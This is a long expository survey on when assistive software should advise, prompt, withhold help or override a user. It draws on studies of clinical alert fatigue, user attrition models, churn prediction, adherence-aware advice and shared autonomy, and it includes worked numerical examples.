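Research on hospital software can cover a longer period, because doctors work with its warnings for years. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years. The software reminded them of recommended care, such as a vaccine or a screening test, and a typical clinician saw more than 4,000 reminders a year. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one per visit, and 10 per cent less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

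This study supports only part of Steyvers and Mayer's model, though they cite it for the claim that people become desensitized to warnings over time. Repeated reminders resemble redundant advice, and clinicians who got more of them accepted fewer. But when Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders month by month, they found no decline in acceptance. They do mention an earlier study in which responses to one alert, about recruiting patients for a trial, fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks. If the problem is overload during a visit, an unnecessary alert makes clinicians less likely to respond to other alerts in that visit, but not to next month's. The assistant should then limit how much it says at once, and has less reason to stay silent today so that the person will listen tomorrow. The finding about repeated reminders also comes from comparing clinicians who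 differ in other ways, so it can't show that fewer reminders would make any one of them more responsive.

There is little agreement on what alert fatigue is. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a working definition. Most counted alerts or how often clinicians overrode them. But a doctor who dismisses a useless alert is behaving correctly, so a high override rate doesn't show fatigue. Ray and colleagues suggest looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Without such measurements, a designer has little basis for choosing a value of η.

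Hospitals can apparently remove many alerts without harm. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 81 per cent of physicians felt overwhelmed by the number of alerts and 55 per cent admitted to dismissing some unread. The hospital then removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and prescribing didn't change significantly. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes a similar result at Valley Children's, where ordering and care stayed the same after the number of alerts fell by more than half. Both results suggest that the removed alerts had little effect. They don't show that doctors became more likely to follow the remaining alerts, which is the benefit expected when Steyvers and Mayer's assistant holds back.

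Some staff do abandon a system that warns too often. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients' pulse and breathing, covers 48 studies of their alarms. The effects were mainly negative in 30 of them and positive in 14. In some cases staff deliberately disabled or avoided the alarms because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. This is complete disengagement from the software, since a useful alarm can no longer reach anyone.

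*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* lists 13 randomized trials, and alerts improved what doctors prescribed in eight of them. An assistant that withholds alerts to avoid tiring people gives up some of that benefit unless it can tell which alerts are redundant.

Two accounts from Meta suggest that this is possible and that the gains from holding back may come late. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram began choosing notifications by how much difference each one would make, rather than by how likely people were to click on them. It sent substantially fewer and saw no decline in use. In terms of the model, a notification is redundant if the person would have opened the app anyway, even if they gladly click on it. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes an experiment in which some Facebook users received only a few notifications for a year. Their use of Facebook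 fell at first but slowly recovered, and by the end of the year they were using it more. A team that had stopped the test early might have concluded that sending fewer notifications drives people away. Both are the company's own accounts, and they report how much people used its products, not whether people were better off for it.

### Lost anyway, or lost through help

The chain model's assistant withholds help because the person is too far from the goal for helping her reach it to be worth the effort, or because she needs no help. Steyvers and Mayer's assistant withholds advice from someone who is doing well so that she will listen when she isn't. The two look the same from the outside, but withholding advice to keep someone listening pays off only if harder decisions lie ahead. On the last day of a programme, extra engagement has no further use, so W is 0 and the assistant should advise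 wherever advice could help at all. The chain model's reasons for withholding don't depend on later decisions. When its assistant withholds help from a patient who is far from the goal and won't exercise without it, the assistant is starting to let her leave.

Both reasons can apply to the same patient. Suppose that in the running example, where G = 10, D = 5 and c = 3, each message also has a probability k of making the patient delete the app that day. The assistant already withholds help at s_1. The table shows how large k must be before it should stop helping at the later levels.

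| Level | Help is worthwhile while k is below |
|---|---|
| s_2 | about 6 per cent |
| s_3 | about 27 per cent |
| s_4 | about 68 per cent |

At s_2 the original decision was close, and she needs several messages before she can go on alone, so a small risk per message is enough to reverse it. At s_4 the assistant should accept a large risk, because she is certain to quit without help. If messages had no other drawback, help would be worthwhile even at s_1 until k reached about 54 per cent. When a message drives away a patient who was about to leave anyway, the loss only happens sooner.

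At s_5 she exercises without help and is sure to recover. One message in that state with a 5 per cent chance of making her quit lowers the assistant's expected value by 0.71, even if sending it carries no penalty of its own. A designer worried about annoying people should therefore start by cutting messages to those who are doing well.

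## What if the assistant does not know how close the person is to leaving?

So far, the assistant in the chain model has known everything about the patient, including her burden, her patience and her chance of quitting on a day she skips. A real app would have to estimate these while deciding whether to prompt her. The chain model has 11 numbers to estimate for each person: four rewards, four probabilities, the discount factor and the strengths of the two kinds of help. Nofshin and colleagues expect an app to get only tens to hundreds of interactions with each person, while online learning methods in robotics need thousands.

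The chance of quitting, p_d, is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because a patient quits only once. While she is still using the app, her record contains skipped days but no quitting, so the value of p_d that fits it best is 0. The assistant therefore has to base its first estimate on what other people did.

### What a wrong estimate does

In the running example (G = 10, D = 5, c = 3), the patient quits on 30 per cent of the days she skips (p_d). At s_2, steering her to the goal is worth −2.69 to the assistant. Letting her go is worse if p_d is above about 6 per cent, so the assistant should help. If it wrongly believes p_d is 5 per cent, it expects her to linger for weeks, so it lets her go and loses 1.56. If p_d is really 5 per cent and the assistant believes it is 30 per cent, it helps her when it should have let her go, but loses only 0.25.

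The estimate makes no difference at the other levels. Steering has a positive value at s_3 and s_4, so it is better than losing her, however quickly she would leave. At s_1 it has a value of −6.23, which is worse than losing her today.

Suppose earlier records show that half of all patients like her quit on 30 per cent of skipped days, and the other half on 5 per cent. If the app is silent during her first days at s_2, each skipped day on which she doesn't quit makes it more likely that she belongs to the second group. After five such days, there is an 18 per cent chance that she belongs to the first group, and helping is still better. After six, the chance is 14 per cent and the assistant should let her go. A physiotherapist might draw the opposite conclusion from six days without exercise, and could well be right. The calculation depends on the chain model's assumption that every skipped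 day carries the same risk, however many came before it.

### Fitting the model to one person

Nofshin and colleagues tested how quickly an assistant can learn all 11 numbers. They simulated 200 people, each attempting the task 15 times, and used the rewards described earlier.

To fit the parameters, the assistant draws many candidate sets at random from wide ranges and calculates how probable each set makes the moves it has observed. It keeps the set that makes those moves most probable and plans as if that set were true. Each candidate set also includes some randomness in the person's choices, so one surprising choice doesn't rule out a set that otherwise fits well.

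The method can learn quickly because it uses what it observes at one level to predict what will happen at others. If a lighter burden gets someone to exercise at s_2, it should also work at s_3 and s_4. Nofshin and colleagues compared it with five alternatives that do not use this link between levels. One was Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state directly from experience. Another estimated how often each action leads to each next state. The other three always raised patience, always lightened the burden, or acted at random.

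When the simulated people behaved like chains, the chain-based assistant needed the fewest attempts to match an oracle that knows the person's parameters from the start. Q-learning needed at least 100 attempts to do better than acting at random. The chain-based assistant also learned fastest about people who moved on a grid that reduces to a chain, because a bigger grid adds states but no new parameters. The method that counted transitions was no better than random on the grid, even after 15 attempts.

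These experiments give the assistant an advantage that no real app has. A simulated person who quits comes back for the next attempt with the same parameters, so the assistant can use what it learned from losing them. The tests of wrong assumptions, described below, report rewards from the sixth attempt. They show that the assistant learns from few attempts, but it would not get even those with a patient who deletes the app on her first attempt.

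The reported results also include only people who reach the goal under the oracle's policy. Nofshin and colleagues explain that this reduces noise and doesn't change how the methods rank. But this restriction leaves out everyone the assistant should let go, so the results can't show how soon it would learn to stop messaging them.

### Which mistakes matter most?

Real people don't behave exactly like chains, so Nofshin and colleagues broke one assumption at a time. In nine of the 12 tests, one of the person's parameters varied randomly from step to step, as it might with mood. Rewards varied by up to 0.5 either way in the small-error tests and up to 2.5 in the large-error tests. For probabilities and the discount factor, the limits were 0.1 and 0.5. The table shows the assistant's average reward in the sixth attempt. Since quitting subtracts 50, a difference of 10 corresponds very roughly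 to one more person in five quitting.

| What differs from the chain model | Chain-based, small error | Best alternative | Chain-based, large error | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden varies | −14.47 | −14.43 | −35.96 | −33.43 |
| Reward for the goal varies | −5.53 | −14.76 | −6.90 | −14.66 |
| Displeasure at losing progress varies | −5.97 | −14.78 | −11.01 | −15.43 |
| Reward for quitting varies | −8.08 | −15.18 | −13.38 | −14.63 |
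| Chance of quitting varies | −5.03 | −14.78 | −6.41 | −12.13 |
| Chance of quitting at s_0 varies | −5.80 | −14.81 | −5.83 | −14.36 |
| Chance of slipping back varies | −5.05 | −14.78 | −5.19 | −13.38 |
| Chance of progress varies | −5.82 | −15.24 | −19.38 | −17.85 |
| Discount factor varies | −7.75 | −15.83 | −20.70 | −21.19 |
| Person doesn't always choose the best action | −7.23 | −16.01 | −24.27 | −23.39 |
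| Wrong distance to the goal | −21.18 | −15.62 | −35.80 | −24.52 |
| Wrong distance to quitting | −10.11 | −15.62 | −27.27 | −24.52 |

The paper counts nine wins for the chain-based assistant at the small error, though the averages it lists show ten. At the large error, the assistant wins seven, and most of its losses are within the margin of error. However, it does clearly worse than the best alternative when it has the wrong distance to the goal.

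Variation in the burden hurts every method, including the oracle, partly because the variation is large relative to the burden itself. The average person's burden was between 0.2 and 1, so a change of 0.5 can double it or cancel it, while the same change hardly affects a goal reward between 5 and 15. But variation in the rewards for quitting and for losing progress did less damage, even though those rewards were just as small and varied just as much. The burden applies to every remaining session, and the modelled person plans each day as if today's burden will last.

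In the running example, help reduces the patient's burden to 0.45, and the heaviest burden she accepts is 0.54 at s_1 and 0.85 at s_2. If her mood randomly adds or subtracts up to 0.5, she will refuse to exercise on about 41 per cent of days at s_1 and 10 per cent at s_2, even with help. She may quit on any of those days. Nofshin and colleagues suggest giving the assistant information that predicts burden, such as mood. Asking her each day how sore her shoulder is might be an easy way to do this.

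Variation in the chance of quitting, by contrast, hardly mattered. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rewards in these simulations made it worthwhile to help almost everyone, so a wrong p_d could rarely change the decision the way it did at s_2 in the running example.

The last two rows of the table come from a grid of eight squares by five. On this grid, two positions can be equally far from the goal but at different distances from quitting, and a chain can represent only one of those distances correctly. With a small error, the assistant still did better than the alternatives when it tracked the distance to the goal but misjudged the distance to quitting. It did worse than the best alternative when it misjudged the distance to the goal instead. Nofshin and colleagues conclude that the chain model can be useful even when nobody can list all the reasons people quit, as long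 as someone can measure their progress accurately.

The break-even formula supports this result, because the number of interventions still needed depends on the distance to the goal. But the result may not apply to an assistant with different rewards. A holding policy sends messages only when the person is close to quitting, so it depends on the distance to quitting, which mattered less in these tests, where the penalty for idle steps had already made holding pointless. The tests also broke only one assumption at a time, and in all of them an expert was assumed to have already decided how to measure progress.

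### Is it worth testing someone's limits?

An assistant could find out how much a person will tolerate by sending a few more messages each week until she objects. *Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) analyses this idea for a platform that gains more by pushing harder, such as a news site that sends more newsletters. Each user has a fixed tolerance θ. The platform knows how tolerance varies across the population but not this user's θ. At each step it chooses a level x. If x is no higher than θ, the platform earns r(x) and the user stays; otherwise the user leaves for good.

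Johari and Schmit prove that the platform should choose one level and keep it, rather than start low and increase the level for as long as the user stays. The best level maximizes r(x)(1 − F(x)), where F(x) is the share of users whose tolerance is below x. They assume that only one level maximizes this product.

For example, if tolerance is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and r(x) = x, then x(1 − x) is largest at 0.5. At that level, half of users leave immediately and the rest stay forever, which is worth 2.5 per user at a discount factor of 0.9. A platform that starts at 0.25 and moves up to 0.5 at the next step gets only 2.44.

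The proof compares a policy that moves up from level y to a higher level z with one that uses z both times. Users who can't tolerate y leave under either policy. If a user stays after the first step, the platform learns only that they tolerate y, and it then chooses z, which it could have done from the start. If the user leaves, the platform learns that their tolerance is below y, but too late to use that information.

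If tolerance is redrawn at random at every step, the best level is again constant but much lower, at 0.24 in the same example. Staying after one message doesn't make the person any more likely to stay after the next, so each step brings a new risk of losing everything that would have followed. An assistant that gives more weight to the future should be gentler still, and at a discount factor of 0.99 the best level is 0.09. The discount factor does not affect the best level when tolerance is fixed.

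A person's tolerance probably has a fixed part and a part that varies from day to day. In that case, the best policy generally raises the level over time and is hard to compute. Johari and Schmit show that a constant level works nearly as well when the daily variation is either very small or large compared with the differences between people.

Testing limits can still help the users who come later. When the platform doesn't know how tolerance varies, it can try different constant levels on successive users. Johari and Schmit give a method for this whose total regret over n users grows no faster than √(n log n), so the average loss per user shrinks towards zero. In their simulation with 2,000 users, the best results came from a different method, which measured the exact tolerance of the first 110 users and then chose one level for all the others. That method also had the advantage of being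 given r(x). In practice, it would have to push each of those 110 people until they left, which a health programme could hardly justify.

### When people complain before they leave

All this changes if a user who has had too much sometimes stays and shows it, perhaps by ignoring a notification. In the second version of Johari and Schmit's model, a user stays with probability p when the platform exceeds their limit, and the platform earns nothing at that step.

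Suppose half of an app's patients tolerate two messages a week and half tolerate three, each message is worth 1, and the weekly discount factor is 0.9. If patients leave as soon as they get too many, the app should send two a week, which is worth an average of 20 per patient. Sending three is worth 15, because half of the patients leave immediately. Now suppose 80 per cent of annoyed patients complain and stay. The app can then start with three messages and switch to two for those who complain, which is worth 22.2. In this example, starting with three is better if more than about 56 per cent of annoyed patients stay. A button that lets patients ask for fewer messages might therefore help the app more than a better estimate of each patient's tolerance.

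When there are many possible levels, the best policy starts like a search that repeatedly halves the range where the limit could be. But Johari and Schmit prove that, under some conditions on how tolerance is distributed, the search stops before it finds the limit. Once the range is narrow enough, the platform stays at the bottom of it, because a slightly higher level isn't worth the risk. This holds even if nobody ever leaves, since each step above the limit still earns nothing.

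Their numerical results also show that if few annoyed users leave, the platform should start above the level that would be best without complaints. If most of them leave and the future matters a lot, it should start below that level.

*Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (Yang, Liu and Ying, 2022) studies when it is best to experiment. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and learns only about the option they chose. In this paper, an app recommends one item at a time, and the chance that the user leaves depends on whether they liked the current item and the previous one. Users who leave come back later for another visit.

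The algorithm keeps an estimate of how often people like each kind of item, with a margin of error that shrinks as evidence builds up. After the user likes an item, it chooses the kind with the highest estimate plus margin, which favours kinds it has little data on. After the user dislikes an item, it chooses the kind with the highest estimate minus margin, which favours kinds already shown to be well liked.

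In one of the paper's examples, users leave only after two disliked items in a row, and they like the better option 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. Choosing the worse option loses an average of one future "like" if the user liked the previous item, but ten if they disliked it.

Yang and colleagues prove that the total regret of this method grows only with the logarithm of the number of visits, and that no consistent method can do better in the long run than a refined version of it. The proof requires that mistakes do more harm after a disliked item than after a liked one. If the reverse is true, the app should experiment after disliked items instead. The model also lets users return, so an experiment that goes wrong ends only one visit, whereas the shoulder patient who deletes the app doesn't come back.

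### When different people leave for different reasons

The assistant may also be unsure what type of person it is helping. In *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits*, Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues (2022) describe an app that recommends categories of articles to users of several types, without knowing which type each user is. A user who doesn't click may leave for good.

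If all users are of one type, the app should always recommend the same category. If P is the chance of a click and Λ is the chance of leaving after no click, the best category has the highest value of P/(Λ(1 − P)), which is the expected number of clicks before the user leaves. For example, a category with a 60 per cent chance of a click yields three clicks on average if half of the users who don't click leave. One with a 50 per cent chance of a click yields five if only a fifth of them leave, so the less popular category is better.

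If there are two types of user and two categories to recommend, and users leave the first time they don't click, the best policy changes category at most once. In the paper's example, 40 per cent of users are type x and 60 per cent are type y. Type x users click on the first category 50 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent of the time, while type y users click on the first 28 per cent of the time and the second 39 per cent of the time. The app should start with the second category, which suits type y. Each click makes it slightly more likely that the user is type x, and from the seventh recommendation on, the app should offer the first category.

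The switch hardly matters in that example, because only about one user in 270 stays long enough to see it. On average, it adds roughly 0.00001 clicks per user. The example proves that a fixed choice isn't always optimal, but an app with users this impatient would gain more from a better first recommendation. When the app must also learn the click rates, Ben-Porat and colleagues give a method whose total regret over T users grows no faster than √T ln T.

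*Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives an example in which planning matters far more. Half of the users like the first category 95 per cent of the time, and the other half like it only 10 per cent of the time. The two groups like the second category 79 and 81 per cent of the time, respectively. An app that looks one step ahead always recommends the second category, and users like 4.01 items on average before they leave. The best policy always recommends the first category and raises that average to 9.55. Nine in ten of the second group leave at once, but users in the first group like 19 items on average.

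Keinan and Ben-Porat call this average the social welfare, though almost all of it goes to half of the users. They prove that the best policy can outperform the short-sighted one by an arbitrarily large factor, and that in a broad range of cases the best policy settles on one category after a finite number of recommendations. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) acknowledges that the assumption behind such results is too stark, since real users may stay after a bad recommendation or show how much they disliked it.

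The regret guarantees in these models cover totals over many users or visits. A company can infer from them that its app will do well eventually, but they give little assurance to the first patients who use it.

### Can an app predict who is about to leave?

Simulations of planning often avoid this problem. Pulick and colleagues had to infer from trial data how willing each patient was to follow advice, but the assistant in their simulations could observe it exactly. A real app has only the person's past behaviour and what they reported when they joined.

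Several recent studies measure how well such records predict who will leave. They often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who leaves than to a randomly chosen person who stays. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

*Machine learning predicts weight change in a real-world digital health application* reports an AUC of 0.81 for predicting who would still be active in weeks 9 to 12 of a weight-loss programme from only what people reported at the start. Adding four weeks of app-use data raised the AUC to 0.90, and adding people's weight at week four did not improve it further. *Predicting measurement continuity in home blood pressure monitoring using machine learning* reports an AUC of 0.93 for predicting 28 days ahead whether people would stop measuring their blood pressure, and 0.85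 for predicting it 56 days ahead.

Behaviour seems more informative than background in other settings too. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that predictions of who would leave a course got much worse without data on activity and progress, while fixed traits mattered less. *EngageTriBoost* (2026), on digital mental health programmes, says that models based on fixed characteristics are often inadequate. An app has recorded little of a patient's behaviour in her first days, so that is when it has the least information about her.

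Early departures can also be too rare to predict reliably. In *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy*, only 6 to 7 per cent of participants dropped out early, and the main models had no data on what people did in their first week. At such rates, even a model that ranks people's risk well produces many false alarms. Suppose 65 of 1,000 people will leave early, and a model flags 80 per cent of them along with 20 per cent of those who will stay. It flags 239 people, of whom 52 will leave, so nearly four in five warnings are wrong. *Prediction of Adherence to an Online Wellness Program* explained only a modest part of the differences in adherence between people, and suggests that much depends on unmeasured factors such as motivation, stress and feeling unwell.

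Even if the assistant could predict perfectly who will leave, it couldn't decide whom to help from that alone. Without help, the patient in the running example is certain to quit from both s_1 and s_4, so she would get the same risk score at both levels. But each intervention is worth at most 2.56 to the assistant at s_1 and 10.58 at s_4, because the amount of help she still needs differs. This is another reason to measure progress as well as risk.

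Predictions also depend on the help people were getting when the data were collected. The blood pressure figures come from a period when the app was sending push notifications. If daily prompts keep the patient exercising at s_4, her record looks like that of someone with no intention of leaving. An assistant that stopped prompting her because of her low risk score would lose her. To measure the prompts' effect, it would have to withhold some of them at random, and at s_4 each withheld prompt carries a 30 per cent chance that she quits.

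## What changes when the assistant can do the task itself?

The assistant in the chain model can't exercise for the patient, so the task ends when she leaves. But software that helps with a tax return can fill in the remaining boxes itself. This kind of arrangement is known as shared autonomy. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a user and an autonomous system working together towards shared goals. The assistant may take over completely, override a single action by the person, or suggest an action that the person can ignore.

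### When leaving no longer ends the task

If the person leaves, an assistant that can do the task itself can carry on alone or stop safely, for example by applying for a later deadline. The fallback value, F, is the value to the assistant of the better of these two options. F replaces −D in the comparison between steering the person to the goal and letting her go.

Suppose a woman is preparing a tax return in six stages and behaves exactly like the shoulder patient in the running example. The assistant's numbers are the same (G = 10, c = 3, γ = 0.95), so letting her go is worth 0.851F, and help again makes a difference only at s_1 to s_4.

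| What happens after she leaves | F | Letting her go | The assistant helps at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody files the return | −5 | −4.25 | s_2 to s_4 |
| The assistant gets a later deadline, at no loss | 0 | 0 | s_3 and s_4 |
| The assistant files a poor return | 4 | 3.40 | s_4 |
| The assistant files a good return | 7 | 5.96 | no level |

The assistant should start helping later as the value of the fallback, F, increases. Once F reaches about 6, it should never help, even at s_4. A positive F also removes the reason for a holding policy, because delaying her departure postpones a gain instead of a loss.

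So far F has been the same at every level, but it may well depend on when she leaves. Early on, the return needs receipts and facts that only she has. Suppose the assistant has everything it needs once she reaches s_3, and that finishing alone from there is worth 8. If she leaves before s_3, nobody files the return and the assistant loses 5.

| Level | Best plan that starts with helping | Withholding | Best action | Best action with no fallback |
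|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_1 | −1.19 | −4.25 | help | withhold |
| s_2 | 2.68 | −4.25 | help | help |
| s_3 | 2.68 | 6.81 | withhold | help |
| s_4 | 5.10 | 6.81 | withhold | help |

Without a fallback, the assistant withholds help far from the goal and helps close to it. This fallback reverses that rule, so the assistant helps early, until it has what it needs, and then lets her leave. Helping at s_1 is now worthwhile because only two levels of help lie ahead instead of four.

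If the assistant is allowed to take over while the person is still there, it should do so at s_3, because finishing at once is worth 8 and waiting for her to give up is worth 6.81. At s_5 it should leave the work to her, because she will finish unaided, which is worth 9.38.

She may also leave more work unfinished once she knows that the assistant can finish it for her. In the chain model, her reward for quitting is fixed, at 1 in this example. If she still gets a finished return after quitting, and that return is worth 8 to her, then at s_5 drifting is worth 4.36 to her and finishing the work herself is worth 4.05. She would therefore stop one stage before the end, and the assistant's value there would fall from 9.38 to 6.81 if it waits for her to leave.

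Many of these tasks have no such fallback. An assistant that writes a student's essays, for example, completes the course without teaching the student anything. If a designer counts a finished essay as success, F will be far too high, and an assistant that follows the formulas will let students leave.

### When good advice makes things worse

An assistant that can do the whole task well may still be a poor adviser, because its advice can lead the person into a situation she can't handle alone. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, show this with a task of at most two choices. Going left at the first choice earns 0.5 and ends the task. Going right earns nothing but leads to a second choice, where right gains 1 and left loses 1. The best plan is to go right twice, for a total of 1. An inexperienced user goes left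 at the first choice and gets 0.5, and she would pick at random if she reached the second.

Suppose the assistant suggests going right each time, and she accepts each suggestion with probability α. With probability 1 − α she ignores the first one and gets 0.5. With probability α she reaches the second choice, where she goes right if she accepts again or if her random pick happens to be right. The chance of that is (1 + α)/2, so the second choice is worth (1 + α)/2 − (1 − α)/2 = α to her. Altogether she can expect

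(1 − α)/2 + α².

This is more than the 0.5 she gets alone only if α is above one half. The advice raises her expected reward to 0.74 at α = 0.8 but lowers it to 0.44 at α = 0.25, even though every suggestion is correct.

The assistant can avoid this problem by planning around how the person will actually act. At the first choice, it should suggest going right only if she is more likely than not to accept the next suggestion too. Otherwise it should say nothing, or suggest the safe move she would have made anyway. At the second choice, advice always helps, even if she rarely takes it.

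This requires knowing how often she accepts advice and what she does when she doesn't. Dieckow and Murena's assistant starts without this information and learns it during the task. It estimates how likely each type of user is, draws several types at random according to those probabilities, works out the best advice for each, and uses the results to choose its suggestion. The simulated users walked across a grid towards a target, and landmarks attracted or repelled them. When users accepted at most 30 per cent of suggestions, the learning assistant did as well as one given this information at the start, and clearly better than one that always suggested the best move.

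The worst errors came from overestimating how often the user would accept, which fits the two-choice example. If the assistant estimates α at 0.8 when it is 0.25, it steers her towards the risky choice. If it makes the opposite mistake, she still gets her usual 0.5 and only misses an improvement.

Dieckow and Murena also ran a version in which acceptance decays exponentially and the assistant may stay silent. The assistant learned to save its suggestions for critical states, much like an assistant whose redundant advice lowers engagement. All of these experiments used simulated users in a small artificial world, so the assistant saved its suggestions because of the assumed decay, and the result isn't evidence that real people's acceptance decays this way.

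### Advice for people who follow only some of it

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the general theory in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022). They assume the person has an established way of working and follows each recommendation with a fixed probability, the adherence level. To show that partial adherence is common, they cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a forecasting tool 71 per cent of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8 per cent, and a World Health Organization estimate that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50 per cent.

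In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, the advice leads to a state that the decision-maker normally avoids, such as a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. The new treatment is slightly better if the doctor also follows the advice about what to do next, but if the doctor falls back on old habits, the outcome is bad from then on. At a discount factor of 0.5, the advice does worse than no advice at any adherence level below 95 per cent. As the discount factor approaches 1, the bad outcome counts for more, and the loss grows without limit. They use this to prove that, for any adherence level below 100 per cent, there is some problem in which the theoretically best advice is worse than none by as large a margin as one likes.

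Correcting the advice is fairly easy if the adherence level is known. At an adherence level of 0.6, recommending an action gives a 60 per cent chance of that action and a 40 per cent chance of whatever the person usually does. Including these probabilities makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process, which value iteration can solve. The resulting advice is never worse than giving no advice, because the assistant can always recommend what the person would do anyway. It also never gets worse as adherence rises, which isn't true of advice that ignores adherence.

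Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if saying nothing is best at one adherence level, it is best at every lower one. In their two-choice example, the cut-off is one half. They also mistakenly claim that silence is always best when adherence is low enough. If someone faces a single choice and usually gets it wrong, advice improves her chances even if she follows it one time in a hundred, and ignoring it does no harm. Their paper describes such a case, a series of independent decisions, in which the best advice is the same at every adherence level. The assistant therefore shouldn't stop advising someone only because she rarely listens. It also needs to expect that following one piece of advice and not the next would leave her worse off.

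The harm from ignoring how often a person follows advice depends on what that person does unaided. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet computed the loss for a machine that wears out over time and earns 20 per period until it breaks. The adviser recommends when to repair it. If the operator never repairs the machine unprompted, ignoring adherence does no harm as long as the operator follows at least 88 per cent of the advice, but at lower levels it can reduce the total return by up to 13.3 per cent. If the operator already repairs the machine whenever it breaks, the largest loss is 4 per cent, and it occurs only when adherence is below 35 per cent.

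The main model assumes that the adherence level is the same whatever the assistant recommends. This is doubtful, because people probably accept familiar advice more readily than strange advice. An extension lets adherence vary with the state and the action, but it requires estimating many more numbers.

### Overriding the person

An override is like a suggestion that the user always accepts, but it can still leave her worse off if the assistant can't keep overriding. In the two-choice example, two overrides bring the full reward of 1. If the assistant overrides only the first choice, the user reaches the second and picks at random, which gives her 0 on average. Without any help, she would have had 0.5.

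Designers usually want to limit overrides because people like to stay in control. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways to do this. Under a hard limit, the assistant has a fixed number of overrides for each attempt, and once it has used them up, the person's actions always stand. The number of overrides left is part of the state, so the assistant can learn to save them. Under a soft limit, the assistant receives a penalty for each override, which plays the same role as c in the chain model. In a third version, the designer chooses a target rate, such as 10 per cent of actions, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty to match.

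They tested these methods on simulated players of two video games. In *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft, one player did nothing, one often repeated its previous action, one acted at random a quarter of the time, and one only steered sideways towards the landing site. The fixed penalty generally worked best. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it brought a player who made random mistakes close to the best possible score by overriding 21 per cent of actions.

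The hard limit did much worse with the player who kept repeating actions, because that player took far longer to finish and the same number of overrides had to cover many more steps. A weekly cap on messages in a health app could fail the same way, since the people who progress most slowly need help for longest. With the target rate, the assistant kept overriding whenever the benefit exceeded the penalty, even at a target of zero, so this method couldn't work for someone who wanted very little interference.

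McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, object that a uniform penalty discourages useful overrides as much as useless ones. Their assistant has no such penalty. It doesn't know the person's goal, so it compares its own action with the person's for every goal she might have, and overrides only if its action is better for all of them. For example, if it didn't know a driver's destination, it would let her choose whether to turn left or right, but it would override her if she steered into a wall, because no destination requires that.

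Javdani and colleagues have the assistant act before it is confident of the person's goal, because by the time it is confident, the person may be nearly there and need little help. Their assistant keeps a probability for each goal and chooses the action with the lowest expected remaining cost. If a robot arm could be reaching for either of two cups on the same side of a table, it can start moving that way before it knows which one the person wants. This assistant helps earlier than McMahan and colleagues' does, but it will sometimes push the person away from her goal because it judged that goal unlikely.

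McMahan and colleagues prove that the person and assistant together do at least as well as the person alone if the person plays almost perfectly, and at least as well as the assistant alone if the person plays about as badly as possible. The proof doesn't cover most people, who fall between these extremes. In their Lunar Lander experiments, the same assistant improved the performance of eight different people. These players reported more autonomy with it than with a system that adjusted their actions continuously, and they preferred it to playing alone.

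The rule scores each action by what an expert would achieve afterwards. That is reasonable if the assistant can step in again whenever the person goes wrong. If the assistant has only a few overrides, the rule repeats the mistake from the two-choice example, because the person has to play on from wherever the assistant leaves her.

### Where a few overrides do the most good

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues study this problem in chess, asking which move an assistant should impose on a player who will then continue alone. The strongest engine's move may start a line of play that only a strong player can follow, while a slightly weaker move may lead to a position the player can handle.

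Let V(s) be the player's expected result from position s if she plays on as usual, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. Let Q(s, a) be her expected result if the assistant plays move a now and she plays on as usual afterwards. The gain from overriding is then

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

An assistant that can override only once gains the most by choosing the move with the largest Δ across all positions. But it doesn't know which positions lie ahead, so it has to decide whether to wait. Suppose an override now would add 5 percentage points to her chance of winning, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a later position will offer 20 points. Waiting is worth 6 points on average, so the assistant should hold back, even though stepping in now would help.

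The formula assumes that the player makes all the later moves herself, so it is only approximate when there are several overrides. In Narayanan and colleagues' method, the assistant overrides the player whenever Δ exceeds a threshold, and lowering the threshold allows more overrides.

To estimate V and Q, they trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how players of different strengths move and how their games end. They then simulated single overrides in 100,000 positions at each of five levels. For weak players, rated 800, the move chosen for the player gave a win rate just over 2 per cent better than the engine's move. For strong players, rated 2400, the difference was about 0.3 per cent. With repeated overrides, the player-specific moves remained better for the weakest group when the assistant could override up to half of all moves, but for the strongest group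 only up to 5 per cent. Beyond these limits the engine's moves won more often, as one would expect when the assistant plays much of the game.

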